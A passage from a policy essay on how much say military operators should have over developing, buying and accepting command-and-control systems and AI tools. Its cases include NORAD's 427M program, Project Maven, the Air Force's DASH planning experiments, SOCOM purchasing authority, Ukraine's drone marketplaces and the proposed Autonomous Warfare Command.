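NORAD's own military and civilian staff wrote the software for missile warning and space tracking, while a contractor wrote the communications software. Few commands are so directly involved in development, though the staff who wrote the software were presumably programmers rather than the officers who watched the screens. NORAD also had not chosen the computers they were programming. It had asked for a scientific computer and was given the Honeywell 6080, and good programming could not make up for that difference.

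*NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (GAO, September 1978) reported overruns of more than $100 million. It recommended that the Air Force replace the main systems, repair the mountain's faulty power supply and free NORAD from the standard computers. The Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979 under a new standard called "equivalent operational capability". By Pearson's account, the new system served its users no better than the 1960s equipment it replaced. Pearson adds that NORAD itself chose this way out, so the command had a part in the decision.

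GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of testimony to Congress, mostly blames bad planning, bad management and an effort to "force-fit user requirements" to one kind of computer. It adds that this had become the norm in most Pentagon computer purchases.

The schedule supports that diagnosis. Choosing and contracting for the 427M computers took 34 months, which was normal for NORAD, but converting the software took 69 months instead of the usual 12. A mismatch between the computers and the job would cause this kind of delay, although confused management could have caused some of it too. The Air Force's inspector general also judged 427M a failure because it did not meet its users' needs. The inspector general named both causes, along with the program's size and complexity, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

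### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, two months after the Air Force accepted the system, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force put bomber crews on standby and sent up fighters. NORAD contacted its sensor sites, none of which had seen a launch. Somebody had fed a training scenario into the live computers by mistake.

The false missile warnings of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent continuously to other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines while NORAD, which had no display of its own outgoing messages, told callers that it had detected nothing. Engineers kept the equipment running in the same configuration to find the error, and three days later it produced another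 false warning.

Pearson attributes many of the failures directly to 427M. He argues that the extra hardware and complicated software NORAD needed to make the unsuitable standard computers work made breakdowns more likely. GAO blamed mistakes in procedure and too few checks on outgoing messages. A congressional committee had asked GAO whether the Brooks Act, the 1965 law on buying government computers, was at fault. GAO found no evidence that the law or the purchasing rules had caused either the false alarms or the program's delays.

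GAO's explanation of the alarms is the better one. The faulty chip was in a communications machine from another company, Data General, and a training tape could have caused a false alarm just as easily on a more powerful computer. The repairs also support GAO's explanation, since none of them required new main computers. NORAD moved testing to a separate $16 million site, changed the format of the line checks, and added software checks and a display of outgoing messages. Pearson's argument about complexity may still be right about the system's general reliability. So 427M is good evidence that overriding a command's stated needs can produce a poor system, but weak evidence that doing so causes false alarms.

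Responsibility in this case was also divided awkwardly. The U.S. Department of Defense (1981) told Congress that acquiring and using computers at NORAD was the Air Force's specific responsibility, but NORAD's commander had to judge within minutes whether an attack was real.

In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs finally allowed the warning system to stop using the standard computers. Four years later the head of GAO told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher 1985) that NORAD was still using them and that replacements would not be ready before 1992. According to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989), the Air Force had by then spent almost eight years on five modernisation programs without putting any phase into operation. It planned to have spent more than $775 million by the end of that fiscal year and expected to need at least $535 million more. In 1991 GAO found that the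 Air Force was again deferring requirements to keep to its near-term budget and schedule, and in 1994 GAO was still reporting integration problems.

Being free of the wrong equipment had clearly not been enough. But we cannot tell from the later programs what would have happened if NORAD had run them, because the Air Force managed their development and integration.

### Scientists and fighter controllers

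Before the Second World War, the scientists developing British air defence worked much more closely with the people who would use it. In 1936 Robert Watson-Watt's radar team made its base at Bawdsey Manor, on the Suffolk coast. Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the government's air defence committee, encouraged the Royal Air Force (RAF) to study how ground controllers could guide fighters to an attacker, in trials at Biggin Hill. According to Purbeck Radar, a history website, the trials convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day. Watson-Watt expected a good daytime defence to drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud, so his team also started work on radar that an aircraft could carry.

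Radar could detect aircraft, but the RAF still needed a way to use the detections. Two stations might report the same raid in slightly different places, and a controller who took them for two raids could send fighters after bombers that did not exist. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on reporting. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes how the group and the RAF together developed the "filter room", where staff compared and assessed the raw reports from several stations before passing anything to the fighter controllers. The scientists had tried a more elaborate reporting apparatus, but it was so unreliable that they dropped it and used the telephone. NORAD was never free to drop its Honeywell computers in this way.

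In *British Radar in WW2*, Watson-Watt attributes the success of British radar to "intimate and continuous contact" between the people who could frame the question and the people who could answer it. He quotes Lord Swinton, then air minister, as saying that the scientists were an integral part of the Air Staff from the start.

Both men were describing their own success, and Britain also had an unusually clear problem and the urgency of an approaching war. The initiative did not come mainly from operators, either. The RAF could hardly have asked for radar before scientists showed that it worked, and a scientist prompted the Biggin Hill trials. The example supports continuous contact better than it supports giving operators the final decision.

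### How an Army corps shaped Maven

Maven is a more recent case of operators working beside developers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven with suppliers. The study, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, draws on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one exercise. It describes the program before the Pentagon's reorganisation of 2026.

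The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to Maven. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project from the Pentagon, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. Two officers at the corps were willing to work with him: General Michael Kurilla, who later led Central Command, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer. Together they turned the work towards finding and striking targets. Operators therefore had a large say in what Maven became, but partly because Cukor had sought out operators who shared his interest.

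Developers built, tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles, which the corps timed to match its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding a target, checking that it was lawful, getting approval and assigning a weapon. They began with simple simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, and Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps could handle targets, not by whether developers had finished a planned feature. This let developers change their plans, and let the corps see within about three months whether anyone had acted on its complaints.

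Engineers from the companies worked alongside soldiers during exercises and on deployments abroad, where they taught people to use the system and noted which features helped or annoyed them. Soldiers once noticed that a detection algorithm still worked but performed worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it for different conditions. At other times operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. Both examples support the claim that users notice faults early, at least the visible ones, though the developers still had to make the repairs.

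Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The earlier cell had the support of more than 2,000 people. This is impressive, but the corps was in an exercise, while the earlier cell was at war with an enemy trying to interfere. The corps also had the benefit of twenty more years of progress in computers, sensors and communications. The comparison is better evidence of the software's value than of the value of letting soldiers shape it.

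Not all soldiers were enthusiastic. One said early on, in stronger language, that the AI did not work, although Probasco found that experience overcame much of this scepticism. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gives Maven a "C".

Other units may find the arrangement hard to copy. O'Callaghan and Cukor both understood military operations, AI and government contracting, and few officers know all three. Senior officials protected them from an institution that resists disruption. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss, because they found the problem interesting or important. Small firms often cannot afford that, and even large ones are unlikely to do it for every corps. Now that the Pentagon runs Maven as a central program with tens of thousands of users, XVIII Airborne Corps will probably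 have to compete with many other units for the developers' attention.

### Experiments with AI planners

Since 2025 the Army and Air Force have asked soldiers and airmen to help develop AI that proposes courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the Army Research Laboratory, was part of a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to an Army release on DVIDS, the military's media service, the laboratory has worked on it for more than four years with the Army directorate responsible for future command and control, using regular experiments with soldiers.

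Leaders can tell the planner what they want by drawing on a shared map, which is meant to cause fewer misunderstandings than typing instructions. Researchers can also swap components without rebuilding the whole system, so they can respond to soldiers' feedback with fairly little work. The release describes cutting planning from days or hours to seconds but gives no measured results. The soldiers appear to have an advisory role, since the laboratory decides what to change.

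The Air Force has published numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), experiments that bring software companies together with airmen who manage air battles. The commander of the unit that hosted DASH 2 in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025 told the U.S. Department of War that the unit's job was to put new tools into operators' hands under realistic conditions.

The companies at DASH 2 had spent only two weeks on development. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two of them each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with humans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. That is a good reason to let people who can recognise a bad plan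 see the software early, while it is still easy to change.

The volume of solutions is less useful than it sounds because someone has to find the invalid ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70 per cent are valid, 90 of those 300 are not. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with a more measured account at a conference a few days later. Hallucinations are answers that an AI system makes up. A plausible but impossible plan may take longer to reject than an obviously bad one.

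DASH 3 followed that September. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The Air Force also says the machines were "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes, so the figures may come from different comparisons.

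The gap in quality is large, but the test favoured the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the headline result came from the best of several tools, and that the scenario involved several services in a way that Air Force training does not usually cover. Comparing the best machine with typical people on an unfamiliar problem tends to exaggerate the machine's advantage, though it is hard to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent this way.

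DASH measured what the tools could do, not how much say operators should have over them. Answering that second question would take something like an experiment in which two equally good teams of developers had the same problem, money and time. One team would work from a written requirement, and the other would let operators set its priorities every week. A separate group of operators would then try both products without knowing which was which. None of the cases described here comes close to such an experiment.

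Comparing more projects would not necessarily show whether involving users makes projects succeed. Users tend to give their time to projects that are already going well, so success may lead to involvement as well as result from it. Good managers probably consult users and also do many other things right. And if researchers measure success by asking users whether they are satisfied, people who helped to build a system may rate it more favorably. The cases are more convincing where they show a mechanism. In 427M one can trace the extra software and late delivery to the wrong computer, and in Maven one can trace a better algorithm to a soldier's complaint about the weather.

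### What operators do not think to ask for

People who use a system every day may only ask for a faster version of it. A staff that plans on paper maps may ask for bigger tables. The 1982 AFCEA study gave this objection some support, observing that users describe their needs in terms of the automation they already know. Soldiers' early scepticism about AI for artillery also fits the pattern, as does the RAF's reliance on scientists to show it what radio could do.

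NORAD is a counterexample. It foresaw its work shifting from aircraft to missiles and satellites, and asked for a kind of computer it did not have. The request was more farsighted than the decision to refuse it. NORAD could anticipate its needs because it understood its job well and had enough technical staff to work out what the job required.

Operators' advice is therefore likely to be most useful when it describes the task and how they will judge success. "Find launchers under trees within ten minutes" leaves developers free to propose a new sensor or a different kind of model, whereas "Make the map window larger" does not. O'Callaghan's practice of setting goals for 90 days at a time left developers this freedom, and frequent trials then let soldiers react to things they would never have requested.

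Showing operators a prototype tends to limit their feedback to that prototype. Soldiers at a trial of an AI planner will suggest improvements to the planner. They are less likely to say that their plans usually go wrong for lack of fuel data, and that they would rather have the money spent on getting that data. Operators who work beside developers help improve whatever the developers have brought, but somebody still has to ask operators before the work starts whether they need it at all.

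### One unit's wishes and the whole force

A system that suits one unit may not suit others. XVIII Airborne Corps wanted faster targeting for artillery and got the attention of an unusually well-funded AI project. This diverted money and technology from the intelligence community's original plans. Analysts who had expected help with their own work may reasonably have felt it was unfair that a persuasive corps was served first.

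Even within one unit, operators can want different things. Army leaders hope Maven will help them make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A commander may see that speed as the purpose of the system, while the analyst who has to check the pictures may want fewer targets and more time. Engineers who sit beside the analyst but take their goals from the commander will hear both views and probably build what the commander wants.

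Involving more units before the design is settled is part of the answer. The Marines were the first service to join the Army in the Maven exercises. Other services and combatant commands connected their own tools in October 2021, and NATO members took part in 2023. Maven can also show people different data and screens according to their role, so units that disagree do not always have to settle on one design. But the newcomers joined a platform that one corps had already done much to shape, and their participation does not show that they would have chosen the same priorities.

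The opposite mistake is just as possible. In the 427M program, the Pentagon put the needs of the whole force first, and NORAD got computers that could not do its job. GAO proposed a sensible compromise in 1981, under which NORAD could choose computers that met its own requirements as long as they could still exchange information with the rest of the worldwide system.

Four years later Bowsher described a problem that this compromise would not have solved, because command centres needed to interpret data in the same way as well as exchange it. NORAD's computers and those at three other command centres processed the same warning data differently, so two headquarters could receive identical information and assess an attack differently. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980, and about half remained.

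Separately developed AI detectors could easily cause the same trouble. Suppose one corps persuades its developers to retrain a detector for snow, while a neighbouring headquarters keeps the old version. In the same drone picture, one version might find four launchers and the other two. The corps may well be right to want the detector retrained for snow, but the developer should test the new version on the neighbour's pictures before either headquarters relies on it, and the neighbour should have a say in whether to adopt it.

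## Say over money and suppliers

NORAD had influence over requirements but lacked purchasing authority, which is the power to commit public money to a supplier. It spent years explaining why it needed a scientific computer, and the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs still bought it a business machine. With purchasing authority, NORAD would not have had to persuade them, but it would still have been under the defence secretary's order to use the standard computers.

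Purchasing authority is often split between organisations. A headquarters may have a budget but rely on another organisation's lawyers and contracting staff, and a unit may choose equipment from a list while somebody else pays. It therefore helps to ask who holds the money, what they may buy, how much they may spend and who checks. Two American commands, the British armed forces and Ukraine's brigades have had different arrangements.

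| | Who holds the money | What they may buy | Ceiling | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Special Operations Command | The command's headquarters | Equipment that only special operations forces need | Its own line in the defence budget | Its inspector general, an assistant defence secretary and Congress |
| US Cyber Command, at first | The command's headquarters | Equipment and services for cyber operations | A yearly cap in law | The defence secretary's office and Congress |
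| British front-line commands after the Levene review | The headquarters of each service and of the joint command | Most equipment for their own forces | Each command's share of the defence budget | The Ministry of Defence's head office |
| Ukrainian brigades | State agencies, which credit brigades with funds or points | Drones and related equipment on an approved list | The brigade's balance | Officials who approve products and verify strikes |

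### Special Operations Command

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) trains and equips special operations forces from four services. Congress created it in 1986 and a year later gave its commander the purchasing powers of the "head of an agency", according to the history notes in the U.S. Code. American statutes generally assign purchasing functions to agency heads, so the commander has much the same purchasing powers as the Secretary of the Army. The same amendment required the commander's staff to include an inspector general to audit purchases. A later law, which the contracting website Wifcon reproduces, added an acquisition executive to supervise purchases.

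The commander also has money that the services do not control. USSOCOM's *Acquisition Authority* describes a funding category, Major Force Program-11, that pays for developing, buying and maintaining special operations equipment. A note in the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to give the commander sufficient resources for this work. Without such a provision, the commander could have the power to sign contracts but too few resources to use it.

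The main restriction on SOCOM is that the U.S. Code lets it develop and acquire only "special operations-peculiar" equipment, which the rest of the armed forces do not need. For example, the Air Force buys the C-130 transport aircraft, and SOCOM then pays for the navigation and weapon systems that turn it into the AC-130J gunship. The restriction prevents a good deal of duplication. It would presumably also prevent SOCOM from buying a general C2 platform to replace Maven, though SOCOM could probably pay for an addition that only its own forces needed.

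The Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018) found that SOCOM followed the same rules as the services and in some respects had less freedom, although people often attribute its reputation for buying quickly to special legal powers. James Smith, its acquisition executive at the time, called its speed "a function of scale". In the 2017 fiscal year, SOCOM had $2.08 billion for procurement, about 1.5 per cent of the Pentagon's total, and about 500 of the Pentagon's 156,000 acquisition staff. The services had 150 programs in the largest cost category and SOCOM had none, so its officials could make most decisions at a fairly low level.

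Small programs also attract less scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the estimated cost of one of SOCOM's largest programs, the Silent Knight radar, could double from $391 million to $782 million without triggering the notice that Congress receives when a major program overruns. Some of SOCOM's speed may therefore come from facing fewer questions, which is useful when a purchase is sound but would also let a bad one go further before anyone noticed.

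Another of Smith's explanations was that his buyers worked in the same headquarters as the command's staff and understood what was urgent, and that operators would often accept an "80 percent" solution if they could have it sooner. Buyers in another city would find it harder to offer that trade-off, because they would not know which 20 percent of the requirement the operators could do without.

SOCOM's acquisition record is mixed. Its Advanced SEAL Delivery System program, which developed a small submersible for landing commandos covertly, had considerable problems with cost, schedule and performance before it ended in 2009. The Congressional Research Service cites the program to support observers' view that SOCOM can fail quickly and move on, but that view seems generous. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) examined nine of SOCOM's more than 80 acquisition programs, chosen mostly for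 their cost. Only one of the nine reported cost growth, but most reported delays. Eight had not kept their cost estimates up to date in the command's database, so the low count of overruns may be unreliable.

GAO also compared the programs' methods and found that most of the delayed ones reported using fewer of the practices that leading companies use to develop products in short cycles, which include getting users' feedback throughout. This evidence comes from only nine programs describing their own methods, so it does not establish that neglecting users caused the delays. But it does suggest that a command can control its own money and still fail to consult the people who will use what it buys. The budget is held by headquarters in Tampa rather than by the commandos in the submersible, and headquarters' program offices can lose contact with them as any acquirer can.

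Civilian oversight is weaker at SOCOM, where a serving officer holds acquisition authority, than in the Army, Navy and Air Force, where civilian secretaries hold it. An assistant defence secretary is supposed to check whether SOCOM's programs fit its budget and priorities, but has no acquisition authority. GAO found that the assistant secretary's office was short of staff and disagreed with SOCOM about which meetings it could attend and which program information it could see. Thirteen people have served as assistant secretary since 2017. GAO recommended written rules on access, and the Pentagon agreed.

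Checks on spending matter more as budgets grow. SOCOM's acquisition budget rose from $788 million in 2001 to about $1.91 billion in 2006, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*. Checks designed for a small buyer may be inadequate after five years of war and budget growth.

### Cyber Command and the use of a cap

Congress gave US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries, limited acquisition authority in the defence policy law for fiscal year 2016. It capped the command's yearly spending and later expanded the command's powers.

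A cap makes sense for a command that has never bought anything. Its staff can learn to write contracts and judge bids while their mistakes are still fairly cheap, and Congress can review the results before raising the limit, or let the authority lapse. The contents of the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands* (2006) include acquisition authority for a command responsible for joint experiments, but GAO now counts only two combatant commands with such powers in law.

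Limits on what a command may buy and limits on how much it may spend prevent different mistakes. SOCOM's restriction to purchases peculiar to special operations makes it hard to duplicate what the services already supply, but lawyers and officials have to decide what qualifies. A spending cap is easy to apply and keeps a failed purchase small, but it does not stop a command from buying a system that cannot exchange data with neighbouring systems.

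A spending cap also works less well for AI software than for equipment, because it limits the purchase price but not the cost of leaving the supplier later, which can be the larger risk. Suppose a command pays $2 million a year for an AI planning tool, well under its limit. After three years, its staff have stored their plans in the tool, built their procedures around it and forgotten the old ones. If the supplier then triples the price, the command may have to pay $6 million a year because leaving would cost more.

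### Delegation and its reversal in Britain

Britain tried delegation on a much larger scale. In the 2010s, after a review of the Ministry of Defence by Lord Levene, a businessman and former head of defence procurement, the ministry gave its front-line commands (the headquarters of the Navy, Army and Air Force and a joint command) control of most of their equipment budgets. The commands set requirements and became customers of a central agency, Defence Equipment and Support, which continued to negotiate contracts and manage projects.

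The reasoning was partly about financial discipline. A service that asks for equipment at the centre's expense has an incentive to ask for the best and underestimate the price. Once the service's own headquarters has to pay, a more expensive ship means fewer missiles or less training, and its officers have to choose. This resembles the argument from responsibility, except that commanders here answer for a budget instead of a strike.

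Delegation works less well for things that several commands share. Suppose a data link costs the Army £50 million and saves the Air Force £80 million. The link is worth buying, but an Army headquarters that looks only at its own budget will probably spend the £50 million on something else. The Air Force could offer to pay, if it knew about the link and had money free that year. Otherwise someone above both has to buy the link or order one of them to buy it. This problem comes up constantly with C2 software, because much of its benefit goes to other headquarters.

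In the mid-2020s the government reversed course and centralised acquisition under a new National Armaments Director. The reversal is weak evidence that delegation had failed, because the commands had taken over an equipment plan already under financial strain, and governments reorganise defence ministries for many reasons, including a wish to show that they are acting. But it does suggest that ministers came to doubt whether separate budgets would produce a coherent force.

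Even at its height, this kind of delegation did not reach the units that used the equipment. The term "front-line command" is slightly misleading, because it refers to a service headquarters whose staff work in offices in southern England.

### How Ukrainian units choose drones

Ukraine has given its brigades much more say in choosing suppliers. They can order drones through two online systems, Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence, in addition to the drones the state sends them.

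Under DOT-Chain Defence, the state allocates money to a brigade, whose staff compare products in a catalogue and place an order. The defence ministry's procurement agency signs the contract and pays the manufacturer, which sends the drones to the brigade. The brigade chooses the products and the supplier, but it never handles the money or negotiates a price.

Brave1 Market, run by the government's defence technology program, also accepts points that units earn by fighting. A drone crew films a strike, and its unit submits the video. Officials check what the crew hit and award the unit points based on the target. The unit spends the points in the market, and the state pays the manufacturer.

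Officials can influence what units attack by changing the point values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that destroying a supply truck earns 10 points and a drone costs 2. A crew that uses five drones to destroy a truck earns back what it spent. If officials double the value of a truck, the same strike earns enough for ten drones, so every brigade has more reason to hunt trucks even though nobody has ordered it to. Brigades choose their suppliers freely, but they earn the points they spend by doing what officials have decided to reward.

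There are good reasons to expect the arrangement to work well for drones. A crew finds out within days whether a model still flies when the enemy jams its radio link, and can order a different one next time. A manufacturer whose drones stop working loses orders quickly, without anyone writing a report. The orders also provide information that a survey would miss, because a brigade that spends its last points on a product probably really wants it.

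Points can also distort what units do. They reward work that a camera can record, so a crew that carries water to a cut-off platoon or spots targets for the artillery gains nothing unless officials assign points to that too. Units with many targets in front of them earn more drones, which help them hit more targets, while a brigade on a quiet stretch may have few drones left when an attack comes. Two units may also claim points for the same vehicle. Officials can correct for these problems by changing the point values, checking videos carefully and continuing ordinary supply, but each correction shifts more of the decision from units to the centre.

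### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's leaders now want something similar. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026) reports his view that the lesson from Ukraine is the value of a system built to adapt, rather than of any one type of drone. Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities" and set 1 October 2027 as the target date for establishing it.

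An interim team, Project Agincourt, is to do the preparatory work. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, took leave to lead the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They are to try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which operators, engineers and companies work together in short cycles. According to Military Times, Hegseth said the model involves "distributing decisions and dollars closer to frontline units to combatant commands". Frontline units and combatant commands are very different recipients, since a drone team may be no closer to its combatant command than to the Pentagon.

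Most of this has been announced but does not exist yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes the command as still a concept and says the services will probably keep most acquisition money and buying. The firm's lawyers think the President could create the command under existing law, but giving it budget and acquisition powers like SOCOM's may require legislation. The Senate would also have to confirm its commander.

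Three months before the speech, Hegseth put the Pentagon's drone programs under a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who took charge of the Defense Innovation Unit and two other organisations. The manager's office now runs Project Agincourt, MeriTalk reports. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers say it can recommend how the department divides its spending on autonomous systems and influence what the services buy and test. So the first effect has been to concentrate influence in Washington. That may be a necessary step towards distributing it, since somebody has to take the money from existing programs, but central offices sometimes keep the money and influence they gain.

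West and Strasiser gave more detail in a letter of 19 October, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* summarises. The department would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Each theatre would "build its own mix", because a commander in the Pacific may need different drones from one in Europe. West and Strasiser did not say when operational testing would begin. They also left it unclear whether commanders would hold their own budgets or have the lesser power of choosing from a list of systems.

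By early December the project had a timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the joint force, and instructions to the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December, talks with Congress on acquisition and service-like powers
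- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, initial operational capability

The powers AutoWarCom would need to become a buyer were therefore still under discussion two months after the announcement. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would be quicker than legislation but less secure, because a later secretary could withdraw it. SOCOM's powers have lasted since the 1980s partly because they are set out in law.

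MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that in June the committee approved a bill authorising a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. According to Greenberg Traurig, the command would have its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests, but less acquisition authority than Hegseth wants. The House had no matching provision. RealClearDefense's *Buy Smarter, Fly More* (2026) notes that the annual defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November.

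The services are also forming organisations of their own. The Army's guidance of 1 October creates a portfolio executive for autonomy with centralised acquisition authority, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of AutoWarCom. A unit that wants a particular drone might eventually have to deal with its service's portfolio executive, its service's component, AutoWarCom itself and its own combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that they would not replace one bureaucracy with another, but they could add a new one to those that already exist.

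The Army already has something closer to the Ukrainian model. In *From the Army Acquisition Executive*, Brent Ingraham, who runs Army acquisition, describes an online marketplace that opened in March 2026, where Army units, other government buyers and allies can compare and acquire drones that the Army has vetted. He is describing his own program, and he gives no figures for how many units have bought anything. "Interoperability is the price of entry," he writes. This condition gives units bounded freedom in purchasing, because they choose the drones while the centre keeps control of the rules about connections.

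### What separate buying costs

Units that buy their own equipment are likely to get it sooner and like it better, but they may pay more. Forty brigades that each order 500 drones have less bargaining power than one agency that orders 20,000, and forty staffs will spend time comparing the same products. Ukraine's systems avoid much of this loss by letting brigades choose the equipment while an agency handles the contracts.

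Duplication is sometimes useful, however. If an army buys 20,000 identical drones and the enemy learns to jam them, it may lose all of them at once. If its brigades had chosen five different models, some would probably keep flying. This argument is stronger for drones than for databases, because an enemy can disrupt a radio link much more easily than a file format, and having five file formats causes problems every day.

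Operators can become dependent on a supplier whether a small unit or a central acquirer does the buying. A small unit may not notice that its contract lets only the manufacturer repair a drone or change its software. A central acquirer has lawyers who should notice, but it can commit the entire force to one company. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill include right-to-repair provisions. Both would also make "government purpose rights" the default, which broadly means the government could share a supplier's technical data with other companies doing government work. Such rights matter to operators because being able to choose a supplier is much less useful if they can choose only once.

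Conflicts of interest are easiest to imagine in small units. An officer who picks a drone may have friends at the company that makes it or hope for a job there, and a brigade has no auditors. An inspector general like the one Congress required at SOCOM is a sensible precaution, but harder to provide for hundreds of units. Warfighting acquisition adds to the risk because it deliberately puts operators in close contact with company engineers, though that contact also made Maven's development work well.

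Central buying has conflicts of its own, and they involve larger sums. On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", which told officials to find up to $243.9 million for the company's services by the end of March 2027. The stated purpose was to help the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, so this was not a purchase of C2 software. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, cites two sources who said that a program to embed private-sector executives in military procurement had influenced the memo. An official called such memos routine and not exclusive to any vendor, but declined to name other companies that the program had helped in this way. None of this proves anything improper, but it does show that suppliers can remain involved in decisions that move up to Washington.

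### Drones and shared software

The Ukrainian model depends on several features of cheap drones. A unit can use one without asking its neighbours to buy the same model, and it quickly learns whether the drone works. Many companies make competing products, and a bad choice does little harm because the unit will soon use up its stock.

C2 software has few of these features. If eleven combatant commands each bought a different system, there would be 55 pairs to connect. A common standard would reduce the connections to eleven, one per system, but somebody would have to write the standard and make suppliers follow it. Users also learn slowly whether a C2 system is any good, because they rarely know what they would have decided without it. Changing supplier means moving years of data and retraining staff. A command that chooses badly also harms other headquarters.

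Central funding also has a drawback. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. If the department pays, a command has little reason to ask whether Maven is worth the money or whether a rival would do the job for half as much, and Palantir loses no money if the command is dissatisfied. A command that paid for its own accounts could at least buy fewer of them, but its threat to do so would be credible only if it had another way to see the same data. This is one reason for the government to own the data and the connections even when a company owns the software.

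Drones and C2 software are also more connected than this comparison implies. A drone sends video to a C2 system and may carry its own detector. If a brigade buys an excellent drone but its division cannot receive the video, the drone is less useful than it seems. A new detector on the drone can also change what appears on the division's screens, although nobody at the division chose it. The Army's condition for entry to its marketplace deals with video formats more easily than with differences between detectors.

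Conversely, some parts of a C2 system are quite like drones. A tool that turns a unit's log into a daily report, or translates captured documents for its analysts, can be cheap, easy to judge and easy to drop. A command could reasonably buy such tools with its own funds, as the Defense Science Board had in mind when it suggested giving commands a tenth of their systems' value each year. It would be harder to justify letting a command buy its own version of the map and the target list that every headquarters shares. For those, the commands have a stronger claim to a formal vote on renewing the contract than to eleven separate budgets. That vote would matter only if the department had kept another supplier able to do the work.

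## Say over whether a system is fit for use

A command that cannot choose its supplier may still be able to refuse what the supplier delivers. Accepting a system as fit for use means judging that it meets its specification, works for its users in realistic conditions, and is safe and secure. A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the launchers in an agreed set of pictures has met its specification, but it is useless to a staff whose satellite link is too slow to load the pictures. Even a detector that the staff find excellent is insecure if an intruder can log in and delete launchers from the map.

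Engineers, operators and security specialists are each suited to judging a different aspect of a system's fitness for use. An engineer can check whether a system meets its specification by running it and measuring the results, and operators have little to add unless the specification itself is wrong. Operators are the best judges of whether a system helps them when they are tired and half the radios are jammed, but they need a realistic test to find out. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes this as the purpose of operational testing, which assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets technical specifications. Judging security takes specialists, because attackers look for weaknesses in parts of the system that ordinary users never touch.

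An acceptance decision may not show which of these judgements anyone has made. For example, the Air Force accepted NORAD's 427M computers because they were roughly equivalent to the ones they replaced.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

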